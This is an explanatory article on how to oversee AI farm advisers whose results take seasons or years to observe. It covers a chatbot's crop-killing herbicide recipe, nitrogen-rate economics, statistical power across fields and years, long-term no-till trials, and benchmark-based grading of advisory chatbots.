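# Overseeing AI recommendations when real-world outcomes take seasons or years to observe

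## Why farm advice is judged late

An AI adviser is any AI system that tells a person what to do on a farm, such as a model that calculates a fertiliser rate from soil and weather data or a chatbot that answers a spoken question about caterpillars. Farmers follow the advice to improve a *final outcome*, which is usually profit but can be yield over several years or the condition of the soil. That outcome comes months or years after the advice, so the organisation running the adviser, such as a ministry, company or charity, has to judge the advice before the outcome is known. Agronomy, the science of growing crops, has had the same difficulty with human experts for more than a century. One of its most heavily studied questions is how much nitrogen fertiliser to put on maize.

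The effects of farm advice occasionally show overnight. On 10 July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in Chuzhou in the Chinese province of Anhui, asked a chatbot how to deal with the weeds and insects in his sesame. The fullest account is *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), from the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), whose reporter read Wu's conversation log. The chatbot recommended spraying the field by drone with two herbicides and two insecticides, which Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* names in English as haloxyfop-P, fomesafen, thiamethoxam and an emamectin compound. Wu mixed them and sprayed all 150 mu, about 25 acres. By the next day both the weeds and the sesame were dying, the sesame faster. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026) puts the loss at 150,000 yuan.

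Haloxyfop-P kills grasses and mostly spares broadleaf plants, so that part of the recipe was defensible. Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds, mainly in soybean fields, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* pointed out that sesame is also a broadleaf plant. Technicians told 凤凰网 that growers can use fomesafen around some other crops only by aiming it at the weeds, and that spraying the whole field is certain to kill the crop. When Wu demanded an explanation, the chatbot also named fomesafen as the cause. Wu had never noticed the small print above the conversation, which warned that AI output might be wrong and needed checking.

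His question was a hard one. *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议* (刘, 赵 and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of China's main sesame areas that found 86 species of weed, only 15 herbicides in use, and broadleaf weeds that growers everywhere struggled to control. The right answer may have been close to telling him that nothing could safely be sprayed on those weeds from a drone. The AI Incident Database records the case as *Incident 1654*. The English-language reports retell Chinese coverage, so they should count as roughly one account rather than five, but there is little doubt about the cause.

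The error came to light because the damage was unusually fast, total and easy to attribute. The plants died within a day, which left little time for anything else to harm them, and they died across the whole field, which ruled out a wet corner or a patch of bad seed. A technician could also match the damage to a bottle. In *作物藥害的發生與診斷*, a Taiwanese guide to diagnosing spray damage, 蔣 describes ordinary cases as mostly scattered and single, and complicated and uncertain enough that they are difficult to diagnose clearly and quickly.

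Wu had been asking the software about spraying and fertilising for over a year before this. He was wary at first but came to follow it completely because, he told the reporter, its earlier answers had been fairly thorough. He was judging the answers themselves, and nobody had compared his harvests with anything. If the fertiliser dates he got in 2025 reduced his crop by a twentieth, he had no way of knowing, because nothing died. Most wrong farm advice causes small losses of this kind, and very little of it fails as visibly as the sesame advice did.

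### What AI advisers recommend, and to how many farmers

AI advisers have spread quickly because human ones are scarce. Most countries employ extension agents, who bring research findings to farmers, but *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports about one public agent for every 1,150 farmers in India and one for every 5,000 in Kenya. Shops that sell seed and pesticide fill part of the gap, but they earn money from what they recommend.

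FarmerChat, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green, is one of the larger replacements. Farmers put questions to it by voice, photo or text, about crop planning, pests, livestock, weather and what inputs to use. According to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*, it has passed one million users in India since October 2024 and answered over three million queries, at a cost of 33 rupees per farmer per year, where in-person advice can cost 3,300. (Three million queries from a million users is about three questions each, which is not much to go on if someone wants to know how the service affected a whole season.)

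The Indian government runs its own service, Bharat-VISTAAR, which offers crop advice and information on state schemes. It went live on 17 February 2026, and farmers without a smartphone can reach it by an ordinary phone call, Tech Observer reported. By August it had served over 300,000 farmers and handled more than 7.2 million queries, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers* (2026). The state of Maharashtra has a separate chatbot, MahaVISTAAR, which answers questions about pests, diseases, market prices and local weather. It was downloaded more than three million times in a few months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026).

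American farmers seem to rely more on general-purpose chatbots. RFD News' *Farm AI Adoption Grows While Trust Questions Remain* covers a 2026 survey by the communications agency MorganMyers, in which 75% of farmers and ranchers had used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini for their operations, and nearly half of those used them at least weekly. Yet when Purdue University asked 400 American producers about AI and data-driven tools, 52% said the tools brought "no meaningful benefit", according to AgFunderNews' *Many growers still find ‘no meaningful benefit’ from AI use*. That figure reflects producers' opinions and doesn't measure the tools' effect. Producers in either group could be wrong, because a farmer who followed a recommendation has to guess, as Wu did, what the harvest would have been without it.

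All these figures measure use or opinion, not results on farms. In August 2026, India's junior agriculture minister, Ramnath Thakur, told parliament that the government had not specifically assessed whether farms did better, IndiAgri reported. Bharat-VISTAAR was then six months old, which partly excuses the lack of an assessment, because six months is too soon to judge much of what an AI adviser recommends.

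### Days, seasons and decades

How early is too early depends on the advice. Herbicide damage can show within hours or days. Advice about a pest that is already eating the crop is nearly as quick: Pethe's example is a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize leaves, learns from an app that she has fall armyworm, and gets a recommendation to spray. The caterpillars die that week or they don't. (In Pethe's telling she can't afford the spray, so the advice is correct and still useless to her.)

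Advice on seed variety, sowing date and fertiliser takes a full season to show results. In 2025 the Indian government texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers, and Lokmat Times reports that 31 to 52% of the farmers surveyed changed their sowing or land preparation as a result. Nobody could know whether those changes helped until the harvest.

Nitrogen advice for maize is also hard to judge early, especially when the recommended rate is too high. Maize that is badly short of nitrogen turns yellow, so a farmer can often see by midsummer that the rate was far too low. Maize with too much nitrogen looks healthy, although the surplus costs money and some of it washes into groundwater. Even the harvest alone reveals little about whether the rate was right. Agronomists can work out the economically optimal nitrogen rate (EONR), at which the last unit of fertiliser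 just pays for itself, only afterwards and only where somebody tried several rates. An adviser that learned from complaints would drift towards recommending too much, because farmers can see a severe shortage but not a surplus.

Some advice takes years to show its effects. Suppose a hectare of topsoil holds 50 tonnes of carbon and a better way of farming adds 0.3 tonnes a year. After one year the stock has risen by 0.6%, but two samples from the same field can differ by 5 or 10%, so it takes about a decade to distinguish the change from that variation. Early results can also be misleading. Yields often dip in the first few years after a farmer stops ploughing and may recover later, so an evaluator could reject the practice after two years even though ten years of results would justify keeping it.

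Pesticide resistance is worse still, because the advice that causes it looks best while the resistance is building. A herbicide that works well kills nearly every weed except the few that happen to tolerate it, and those are the ones that set seed. An adviser that recommends the same effective product every spring will get clean fields and happy users for several years.

One recommendation can also belong in more than one of these groups. Rice growers in parts of China spray the herbicide ethoxysulfuron in fields that rotate between rice and tobacco. In field trials, 苗, 李 and colleagues (2024, *乙氧磺隆对烟草的早期药害症状识别及风险管控*) found that its residue in the soil yellows and crumples tobacco leaves, stunts the plants and in severe cases kills them. In pots, more residue led to more stunting. The advice to spray could be good for the rice, but the damage appears in a different crop, and a grower with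 sick tobacco will probably first look for the cause in how he treated the tobacco.

### Four obstacles

Four problems make farm advice hard to judge: delay, noise, confounding and the lack of a counterfactual. They need different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately.

A maize grower gets one result a year, and an adviser with a million users will have given them all the same advice before anyone weighs the first load of grain. The people who run these services therefore use a *proxy measure*, something they can observe early in place of the final outcome. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports that 70% of farmers applied FarmerChat's recommendations within 30 days, citing a study by the survey firm 60 Decibels. (Rural Voice, crediting the same firm, puts the figure at about 60% of active users.) 60 Decibels' *Lean Data Insights For Digital Green* (2025) describes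 the method as phone interviews with 450 farmers. Thirty days after a nitrogen recommendation the maize is still growing, so the 70% is evidence that farmers believed the advice. Software also changes faster than crops do. Digital Green has already launched FarmerChat 2.0, while fields may still be showing the slower effects of what the first version recommended.

Noise is variation that has nothing to do with the advice, and on a farm most of it comes from the weather. Bharat-VISTAAR's first monsoon season, for example, coincides with El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to weaken the Indian monsoon. This El Niño developed in May 2026 and will probably last until February 2027, according to Down To Earth's *As told to Parliament (August 5, 2026)* (2026). If the service's advice raised yields by 3% but poor rain lowered them by 15%, farmers who took good advice would have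 their worst harvest in years. Local bad luck, such as a hailstorm or a broken pump, averages out across 300,000 users. But a weak monsoon affects nearly all of them at once, so for that part of the noise, 300,000 farms in one season are closer to a single observation than to 300,000.

Confounding is a difference in results that comes from something which merely goes along with following the advice, such as better soil or a more skilled farmer. ChiniMandi's *Timely weather forecast helped farmers mitigate crop losses* reports a study of Indian weather advisories in which households that adopted all nine recommended practices saw their annual income rise from 198,000 to 302,000 rupees. That is just over 50%, an astonishing gain if it came from the forecasts alone. But the households that managed all nine probably had some savings, enough labour at the right moment and perhaps a pump, and such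 households would tend to have had better years anyway. The advisories may well have helped, but we can't work out how much from the 50% figure. Large mechanised farms have the same problem. A nitrogen plan assumes working equipment and a field dry enough to carry it, and Fertilizer Daily (2026) observed that the plan loses value if the farmer misses the window, however good the model was. If we compare farmers who followed such a plan on time with farmers who didn't, a good part of the difference in their results comes from their equipment.

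The last and most fundamental obstacle is that nobody ever sees the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened on the same field in the same season under different advice. Suppose an adviser recommends 180 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, and the farmer applies it and harvests 11 tonnes of maize, when 140 kilograms would have produced 10.9 tonnes. If nitrogen costs a dollar a kilogram and maize sells for 180 dollars a tonne, the extra 40 kilograms cost 40 dollars and earned 18. The farmer is 22 dollars a hectare worse off for following the advice, but sees only a good harvest and will very likely recommend the service to a neighbour.

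Published results often omit the comparison needed to interpret them. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports profit gains of "up to 4.7 times" and yield increases of 1.6 times for Virtual Agronomist, a WhatsApp service covering over 350,000 plots in seven African countries, but gives no baseline. The baseline could be the same farmers a year earlier, their neighbours, or a forecast, and each would make the result a different claim. Without it, the figures are weak evidence, even though fertiliser advice on very poor soils could plausibly have large effects.

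### How agronomy came to use randomised plots

If a farmer had a second, identical field under the same weather and management, most of the noise and confounding would disappear, but the farmer would still have to wait for results. Agronomists learned to approximate that second field by dividing up a real one. Splitting it in half isn't enough, because yields vary even across evenly treated ground. At Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London, Mercer and Hall (1911) harvested an acre of evenly treated wheat as 500 tiny plots, and the grain from each ranged from under 3 pounds to over 5. Two equally effective fertilisers, each tried on one of those plots, could easily have seemed to differ. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who joined Rothamsted in 1919, devised a way to deal with this variation and described it in *The Arrangement of Field Experiments* (1926). The experimenter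 divides the field into blocks of fairly similar ground, divides each block into plots, and draws lots within each block to decide which plot gets which treatment. Repeating every treatment in several blocks averages out some of the unevenness. It also shows how much plots differ when they get the same treatment, which the experimenter needs to know to judge whether a difference between treatments is real. Drawing lots means that good soil can favour one treatment only by chance, and the experimenter can calculate how large such chance effects are likely to be. William Gosset, the Guinness brewery's statistician, objected to drawing lots because he thought a carefully balanced layout would usually give a more precise answer. Fisher replied that without randomisation nobody could honestly say how precise the answer was, and agronomy largely sided with him.

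Randomising plots doesn't shorten a trial, which still ends at harvest and shows only which treatment was best for that field in that year's weather. Agronomists call one trial location in one growing season a *site-year*. Because results from a wet spring can contradict those from a dry one, they like to have dozens of site-years before recommending a nitrogen rate.

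## What counts as a correct recommendation, and how long it takes to tell

Before counting site-years, an overseer should write down what counts as a correct recommendation. This standard should specify which outcome matters, at what prices, compared with which alternative, and how large a shortfall makes the advice wrong. For nitrogen on maize, each of these choices can change the verdict. Without a standard set in advance, an evaluator can nearly always find some measure after harvest that makes the advice look good, such as a high yield or, failing that, a low fertiliser bill.

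### Good advice before a bad season

*How Close Are Farmer-Applied Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates To The Economic Optimum?* (Baum and Archontoulis) compares the nitrogen that Iowa maize farmers applied with the most profitable rate in 755 on-farm trials over three seasons. In 2023, 41% of fields got too little nitrogen, and in 2024, 47% did. In 2025, 83% got more than enough, and the average field got 39 pounds an acre too much, even though farmers had applied less than in either earlier year. A warm, wet June and July let soil microbes release a near-record amount of nitrogen from organic matter, so the crop needed less fertilizer. By then it was too late for many growers to adjust, because farmers had applied the nitrogen before planting in 57% of that year's trials, according to Iowa Corn's *2026 June Stewardship Advocate* (2026).

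Those farmers over-fertilised, judging by the result, but their choice was sensible given what anyone knew in April, when nobody had forecast the season that followed. Most people find it hard to separate these two judgements. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 to 3. In one account, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass that would raise the patient's life expectancy by five years but kills 8% of those who have it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although both versions contained the same information about the risks. Across the wider set of experiments, participants who were asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but outcomes still did. A preregistered replication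 with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the same bias.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can help in judging decisions. An evaluator who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a disaster as a hint that the decision was bad. This matters less with software, because the operator can store and check the inputs behind every recommendation. Outcomes from a run of similar decisions also show the true odds, but a single harvest is only one observation.

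A correct recommendation is the one with the highest expected profit given what anyone could have known when the farmer had to act. The rate that turned out best is still a useful check, because an adviser with accurate expectations should do well against it over many fields and seasons, but missing it in one season proves very little.

### Working out the optimal rate

To work out a field's EONR, agronomists harvest each of the rates they tried separately and fit a curve through the yields. Suppose the curve in one field is

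yield = 100 + 1.2N − 0.003N²

with yield in bushels per acre and N in pounds of nitrogen per acre, the units American growers use. (A bushel of maize weighs about 25 kilograms, and a pound per acre is about 1.1 kilograms per hectare.) Without fertiliser the field yields 100 bushels. The first pound adds about 1.2 bushels, each later pound adds slightly less than the one before, and above 200 pounds the yield starts to fall.

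Let maize sell for $4.50 a bushel and nitrogen cost $0.60 a pound. The farmer's other costs are the same at every rate, so they drop out and the profit to compare is 4.50 × yield − 0.60N. At any given rate, one more pound adds 1.2 − 0.006N bushels. It pays for itself as long as those bushels bring in more than 60 cents, which makes the best rate the one where

4.50 × (1.2 − 0.006N) = 0.60

The most profitable nitrogen rate is about 178 pounds, which is below the rate with the highest yield. Going from 178 to 200 pounds would add 1.5 bushels worth $6.67, but the extra fertiliser would cost $13.33. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) uses the same calculation, scoring its learning algorithm for choosing nitrogen rates on crop value minus nitrogen cost.

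The correct recommendation depends on prices, so the overseer has to specify which prices to use. If nitrogen rises to 90 cents between the recommendation and the harvest, the optimum falls to 167 pounds, but the farmer who bought at 60 cents was still right to apply 178.

The correct recommendation depends even more on whose costs count. In *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance across eight US midwest corn belt*, Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2020) charged each tool $2.75 for every kilogram of nitrate lost to the environment under its recommendations, based on what it costs to prevent such losses. If half of each extra pound of nitrogen near the optimum is lost from the field, adding that charge lowers the best rate in this example to about 155 pounds. A ministry worried about drinking water and a farmer worried about a loan could therefore grade the same advice differently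 without either making a mistake, but they need to decide which costs to count before they see the results.

### Flat payoffs

Missing the best nitrogen rate by a little reduces profit only slightly. On this curve, the loss in dollars per acre is 0.0135 times the square of the miss in pounds, so a miss of 10 pounds costs $1.35 and a miss of 30 costs $12.15. The larger loss is 1.4% of the roughly $877 an acre the farmer has left after paying for nitrogen at the best rate. Economists call this a *flat payoff*, meaning a range of choices around the best one over which profit hardly changes.

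The economist David Pannell has complained for years that his profession ignores these ranges. His blog post *Thinking like an economist 24* (Pannell Discussions) gives the example of lime on acid soils in Western Australia. The most profitable rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but anything from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes earned within 5% of the maximum. In *Flat Earth Economics*, Pannell (2006) concluded from such ranges that farmers often have a wide margin for error, and that information for refining their decisions is often worth little.

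Nitrogen trials largely support him. Ransom and colleagues compared 31 ways of recommending a rate at 49 site-years in the American Midwest, where the EONR ranged from 0 to 315 kilograms per hectare. The most accurate method came within 30 kilograms per hectare of the EONR at only 44% of sites. Even so, all but one of the methods earned about as much as the EONR would have. This is because average yield climbs steeply at low rates and is then nearly level, as *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (2026) shows in its analysis of the same trials.

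A sensible standard therefore accepts a range of rates, as American universities already do. The calculator that Iowa State University (2014) describes gives farmers the most profitable rate and the range of rates that earn within a dollar an acre of it. In the example, that range would be 169 to 186 pounds, so an overseer has no good reason to prefer an adviser that recommends 178 to one that recommends 184.

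Missing the best rate can still be expensive, though, which affects how an overseer should score advice. In *Do Farmers Waste Fertilizer?*, Rajsic and Weersink (2007) used trials in south-western Ontario to compare the official recommendation with the rate that turned out best each year. The difference cost less than $10 a hectare in about a third of the trials, but the average was about $50, because in some good years the recommendation was far too low. On the example's curve, errors in either direction are equally expensive. But real yields often level off, so an unnecessary pound of nitrogen costs only its price, while a missing pound in a good year can cost several times as much. A farmer who can't foresee the weather should then apply somewhat more than the average of past optima. Rajsic and Weersink concluded that Ontario's farmers, who did just that, were behaving rationally. An overseer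 who grades an adviser by its average distance from the EONR may therefore mark down the advice that earns the most money, a problem that grading by profit avoids.

The number of farmers who get the same advice also matters. A loss of $12.15 an acre is hardly worth a farmer's attention, but across a million acres it adds up to $12 million a year. If the recommended rate is too high, those acres also get 30 million pounds of surplus nitrogen.

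### The same loss looks different in the yield

Suppose one adviser recommends 30 pounds too much and another 30 pounds too little.

| Nitrogen (lb/acre) | Yield (bushels/acre) | Yield compared with the optimum | Profit compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 (30 too low) | 211.8 | −6.7 | −$12.15 |
| 178 (EONR) | 218.5 | – | – |
| 208 (30 too high) | 219.8 | +1.3 | −$12.15 |

Recommending too little and recommending too much cost the farmer the same. But anyone who judges by yield will reject the low recommendation and approve the high one. A larger trial will only make them more confident, because the flaw is in judging by yield.

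However, the overseer needs a larger trial next, because these differences are small compared with the ordinary variation within a field. If one strip in each neighbouring pair gets 208 pounds and the other gets 178, the true difference is 1.3 bushels, but soil and drainage will push individual pairs much further apart. A standard deviation of 10 bushels between paired strips is plausible. A guide from the University of Kentucky describes a farmer watching the yield change by as much as 20 bushels while harvesting a single field, and K-State Research and Extension's *Establishing on-farm demonstration and research plots* warns against reading much into a difference of 1 or 2 bushels.

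Averaging over n pairs reduces the scatter from 10 bushels to 10/√n, the standard error. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). They get both when the true difference is at least 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 come from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Hence

pairs needed = (2.8 × 10 ÷ difference)²

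Detecting the 6.7-bushel loss from the low advice takes about 18 pairs of strips, and detecting the 1.3-bushel gain from the high advice takes about 464. Ordinary farm trials are much smaller. Kyveryga, Mueller and Mueller (2018), in *On-Farm Replicated Strip Trials*, recommend at least four replications, and with four pairs the smallest true effect a trial would usually detect (the *smallest detectable difference*) is 14 bushels. They also note that agronomists often accept 10% significance instead of 5%. Detecting the 1.3-bushel gain would then take about 366 pairs.

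Measuring profit instead of yield helps more than loosening the test. The extra 30 pounds of nitrogen cost $18, the price of 4 bushels, so the overseer only has to show that it raised yield by less than 4 bushels. It raised yield by 1.3 bushels, which leaves a gap of 2.7, and detecting a gap that size takes about 108 pairs. The low advice takes the same number of pairs, because the farmer saved 4 bushels' worth of fertiliser but lost 6.7 bushels of grain, a net loss of 2.7 bushels. The two errors are therefore equally hard to detect, which seems right given that they're equally bad.

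Another option, which needs fewer strips, is to fit a curve through many rates instead of comparing 208 with 178 directly. Midwestern researchers typically lay out eight rates from 0 to 280 pounds and fit one curve through all of them. The large, easily measured differences at low rates then help determine the curve's shape at high ones. With the same noise per strip, about 70 strips would estimate the 1.3-bushel difference as precisely as the 928 strips in those 464 pairs. This reduction depends entirely on having the right shape of curve. In the journal version of their study, Rajsic and Weersink (2008) fitted four commonly used shapes to the Ontario yields and found no statistical or economic basis for choosing between them.

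### Why more fields cannot replace more seasons

All of these numbers treat the pairs of strips as independent, but fields in the same season share their weather, which can change how much the extra nitrogen adds on all of them at once. Allowing for that gives

variance of the average difference = σ²(year) ÷ years + σ²(field) ÷ (years × fields)

Here σ(field) is the scatter between pairs, 10 bushels, and σ(year) is the standard deviation of the part of the difference that all fields share in a given season. Adding fields reduces only the second term. If σ(year) is just 2 bushels, the number of seasons needed, rounded up, is as follows.

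| Pairs of strips per season | To detect the 6.7-bushel yield loss | To detect the $12.15 profit loss | To detect the 1.3-bushel yield gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 42 |
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 5 | 19 |

Increasing the number of pairs from 20 to 100 saves a lot of time, but increasing it beyond 500 saves almost none. With 300,000 farms in a single season, the smallest detectable difference would still be 5.6 bushels. These figures are a little optimistic because they are calculated as if the size of the year effect were known. It can't be estimated from a single season, and an overseer who has to estimate it from the same few seasons needs about 7 seasons where the table has 5, and about 21 where it has 19.

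Ignoring the year effect is worse than being slow, because it produces false findings. Suppose two rates yield the same over the long run, and an overseer compares them in 464 pairs in one season and treats the pairs as independent. The overseer will calculate a standard error of under half a bushel, when the real uncertainty is about 2 bushels, and will announce a significant difference about two times in three. Analysts make the same mistake within single fields. Cao, Rakshit and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Elements of a Successful Farm-scale Trial*, simulated trials in which the treatment did nothing and analysed every reading from the harvester's yield monitor as a separate replicate. They got false positives in 32 to 40% of the trials. A company that reports a one-season gain "across 300,000 farms" may be making this mistake on a national scale.

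### How much does the optimum move from year to year?

The 2-bushel year effect is an assumption, but Iowa's trials allow a rough check on it. Iowa State University Extension's *Residual soil nitrogen from crop year 2025* gives an average EONR of 196 pounds for 2023 (180 trials), 224 pounds for 2024 (330 trials) and 171 pounds for 2025 (420 trials). Iowa Corn gives 226 for 2024. With so many trials, a few unusual fields can't explain the swings. At a meeting reported in the Iowa Soybean Association's *4R nutrient stewardship event*, the Iowa State agronomist Michael Castellano attributed the 2024 rise to extreme weather.

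Those three averages have a standard deviation of about 27 pounds. If the weather moves the optimum by changing how much yield each pound of nitrogen adds, and the curve otherwise keeps the shape it has in the example, then a 27-pound shift changes the yield from an extra 30 pounds by nearly 5 bushels, more than twice the assumed year effect. With that much variation, it would take about 25 seasons to detect the $12.15 loss and over a century to detect the 1.3-bushel gain. The 25 is only a rough figure, because three years are far too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably and different fields took part each year. Still, 5 seasons looks like the optimistic end of the range. The quantity being measured would also change over such a long trial, since optimum rates in Iowa have been rising for 30 years, according to Iowa State University (2025).

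The same three years show how much of an adviser's error comes from the weather. On the example's curve, an adviser that recommended the three-year average of 197 pounds every year would have lost about a cent an acre in 2023, $9.84 in 2024 and $9.13 in 2025. That averages a little over $6, which no adviser could have avoided without a good forecast of the season. Differences between fields probably cost more. Within each year, Iowa State reports a spread of 31 to 40 pounds either side of the average. If those are standard deviations, giving every field the same rate loses another $17 or so. Part of that figure reflects local weather and measurement error, but an adviser with information about individual fields could avoid some of the loss.

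The year effect is also noise only until someone can explain it. Iowa State University Extension attributes the low optimum in 2025 partly to the warm, wet early summer. An overseer who has measured how temperature and rain change the response to nitrogen can adjust for them, so only the unexplained variation has to average out over the years. However, learning that relationship takes several seasons with contrasting weather.

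### When other climates can stand in for other years

An overseer can shorten the wait by running trials in several regions with different weather. If the trials cover four regions instead of one, and the regions' year effects are unrelated, the year term in the variance falls to a quarter. With unlimited fields, detecting the 1.3-bushel difference then takes about 5 seasons instead of 19. If the year effects have a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 12. So the regions have to be far enough apart that a drought or an El Niño doesn't affect all of them in the same season.

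The fields also have to respond to weather in the same way, and the idea often fails because they don't. The optimum rate in Iowa falls from east to west. Castellano attributes this to higher rainfall in the east and deeper soils in the west, where roots can reach more nutrients. A wet eastern field is therefore a poor substitute for a western field in a wet year, because its soil is different.

In *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2019) used data on farmers in India and Ghana to estimate how strongly rainfall changes the profit from money spent at planting. They then used long rainfall records to calculate how far a single year's estimate would differ from the expected return. In both countries, a single-year estimate of the rate of return had only a 5% chance of falling within 30 percentage points of the expected return. They also tested whether comparing many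 places in one year could substitute for observing several years. Estimates based on rainfall differences between 75 Ghanaian villages in one year didn't match those from following the same farmers through several years. One likely reason is confounding, because villages with more rain on average were also richer. Swings in crop prices changed returns by about as much as rainfall did, and a world price affects every village at the same time, so comparing villages within a year can't show its effect.

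Fields in other regions can replace some years of testing if their weather differs enough that season and their soils, farmers and prices are similar enough that weather is the main difference. Few pairs of regions meet both conditions well. A result averaged over four regions applies to them as a group and may not be much use to a farmer in one of them.

### Effects that take years to develop

Nitrogen acts within the season, but the benefits of not ploughing can take years to appear. *Long-term research avoids spurious and misleading trends in sustainability attributes of no-till* (Cusser, Bahlai and colleagues, 2020) analysed 29 years of results from a research station in Michigan. Since 1989 the station had grown the same rotation of maize, soybean and wheat on six ploughed and six unploughed plots of one hectare each.

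In maize years, unploughed land yielded an average of 0.68 tonnes per hectare more than ploughed land, but the difference ranged from 3.57 tonnes less in 1999 to 2.91 tonnes more in 2008. Across all three crops, the advantage grew by about 0.043 tonnes per hectare per year. Cusser and colleagues calculated that a trial would have to run for at least 19 years to detect a trend of that size with 5% significance and 80% power. With a 20% risk of a false positive, which they thought closer to what farmers would tolerate, it would still take 16 years. Detecting an improvement in how much water the soil held would take 25 years at 5% significance.

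They also tested what researchers would have concluded from a shorter study by analysing every run of three or more consecutive years as though it were the whole experiment. Among runs shorter than ten years, 45 showed a statistically significant trend in yield, and nine of those trends pointed the wrong way. For soil water, 11 of 35 significant trends did. The paper's abstract reports misleading trends in "more than 20% of the periods examined", but its counts show that this is a percentage of the significant short-term results. Among all 379 periods tested for yield, only 12 had a significant trend in the wrong direction. The practical danger is the same either way, because a significant result is what would persuade someone to change the advice.

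The financial results were similar. Not ploughing lost money at first and took 13 years to recover its costs, but by 2017 it was nearly $2,000 a hectare ahead. It was losing ground to ploughing in 37% of the significant trends from periods of three to ten years, but never in periods of more than 20 years. These results come from one site with one soil and one rotation, and the wait could be shorter or longer elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from studies too short to measure it. Of 520 studies in a worldwide review that Cusser and colleagues cite, only 60 had lasted ten years. An AI adviser that learned about ploughing from published research would therefore have learned mostly from the early years, when results can be misleading.

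Quadrupling the number of plots at the station would have halved the noise in each year's result and cut the 19 years to about 12, but only if none of that noise came from the weather. Adding years is more effective because, when researchers fit a straight line through yearly results, the uncertainty of its slope is roughly inversely proportional to the number of years raised to the power of 1.5. Cusser and colleagues add that extra plots couldn't have revealed a benefit that the soil had not yet had time to develop.

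## Testing the advice before any farmer uses it

An overseer can find many of an AI adviser's worst mistakes within weeks, without planting anything. The cheapest way is to ask the adviser questions that agronomists have already answered. Paying agronomists to grade its replies costs more, though a second language model can do some of the grading once agronomists have checked that model's grades. When the advice is a number, such as a nitrogen rate, the overseer can also calculate how much following it would have earned in past field trials, or test it in a computer simulation of the crop. Both methods are quick, but they may rely on field data that took decades to collect.

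### Questions with agreed answers

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes a question set from AIEP, a Gates Foundation initiative that produced five advisory services for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Agronomists chose some of the questions themselves, took others from the 28,896 that users had asked, and wrote reference answers, which resulted in 114 checked question-and-answer pairs. The team has kept the pairs private because a model trained on the answers could score well without being good at agronomy.

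They found it hard to write useful questions with a single right answer. For example, the right amount of fertiliser depends on what grew on the plot before, how much has already been applied, and what the farmer can find and afford. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem and are easy to mark, but farmers don't ask questions in that form.

An alternative is to grade each reply fact by fact. Digital Green, the non-profit behind FarmerChat, does this in Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*. Its reviewers corrected model-written answers to 11,966 questions, and software split the corrected answers into about 110,000 short facts, such as "apply 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice". Each new reply is scored on recall, the share of the reviewers' facts that it contains, and precision, the share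 of its own facts that match theirs. On 1,197 questions held back for testing, extra training on the reviewers' facts raised the recall of GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 26.2% to 50.3% but lowered its precision from 64.3% to 53.3%.

Singh and colleagues consider that a good trade-off because they think leaving out a dose or a safety precaution is riskier than including something slightly imprecise. That seems wrong for pesticides. Wu lost his sesame because the chatbot's recipe contained one product too many. The retrained model also made about 40% more claims per reply, so the number of claims that matched nothing in the reviewers' answer rose by roughly 80%. Some of those claims were probably true but not mentioned by the reviewers, and the score doesn't distinguish them from false ones.

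The choice of reference answers can reverse the result. The same team also scored both versions with FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, a source that presumably has little on urea doses in Bihar. The retrained model scored slightly lower than the original on this test (0.68 against 0.72).

They also counted how often replies to 200 pesticide questions directly contradicted the reviewers' facts. The retrained system produced about three contradictions and the untrained models about six. In any group, at most two of these were doses more than double the recommended one. These numbers are too small to establish much. After n replies with no dangerous dose, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 1.5% for 200 replies. At that rate, a service that answers a million pesticide questions would give 15,000 dangerous doses. To show that the rate is below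 one in 10,000, an overseer needs about 30,000 replies with no dangerous dose.

### What agronomists can and cannot see

The AIEP agronomists also read replies from several language models and rated them for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and how easily a farmer could act on them. They rated all the models very highly and found no statistically significant differences between them.

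The models may have been equally good, but 114 questions were too few to rule out a sizeable difference. If agronomists mark each reply right or wrong and two models each get about 90% right, a test of 114 questions would usually detect only a difference of at least 11 percentage points, by the rule of 2.8 standard errors used for strip trials. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 3,500 questions, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones.

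Agronomists find small differences more easily when they compare two replies side by side. Singh and colleagues showed four agronomists pairs of replies to 308 questions without saying which model wrote which, and the agronomists preferred the retrained model's reply 203 times. They could not call a tie. Only one agronomist read each question, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. A preference also doesn't show that the preferred reply was safe to follow.

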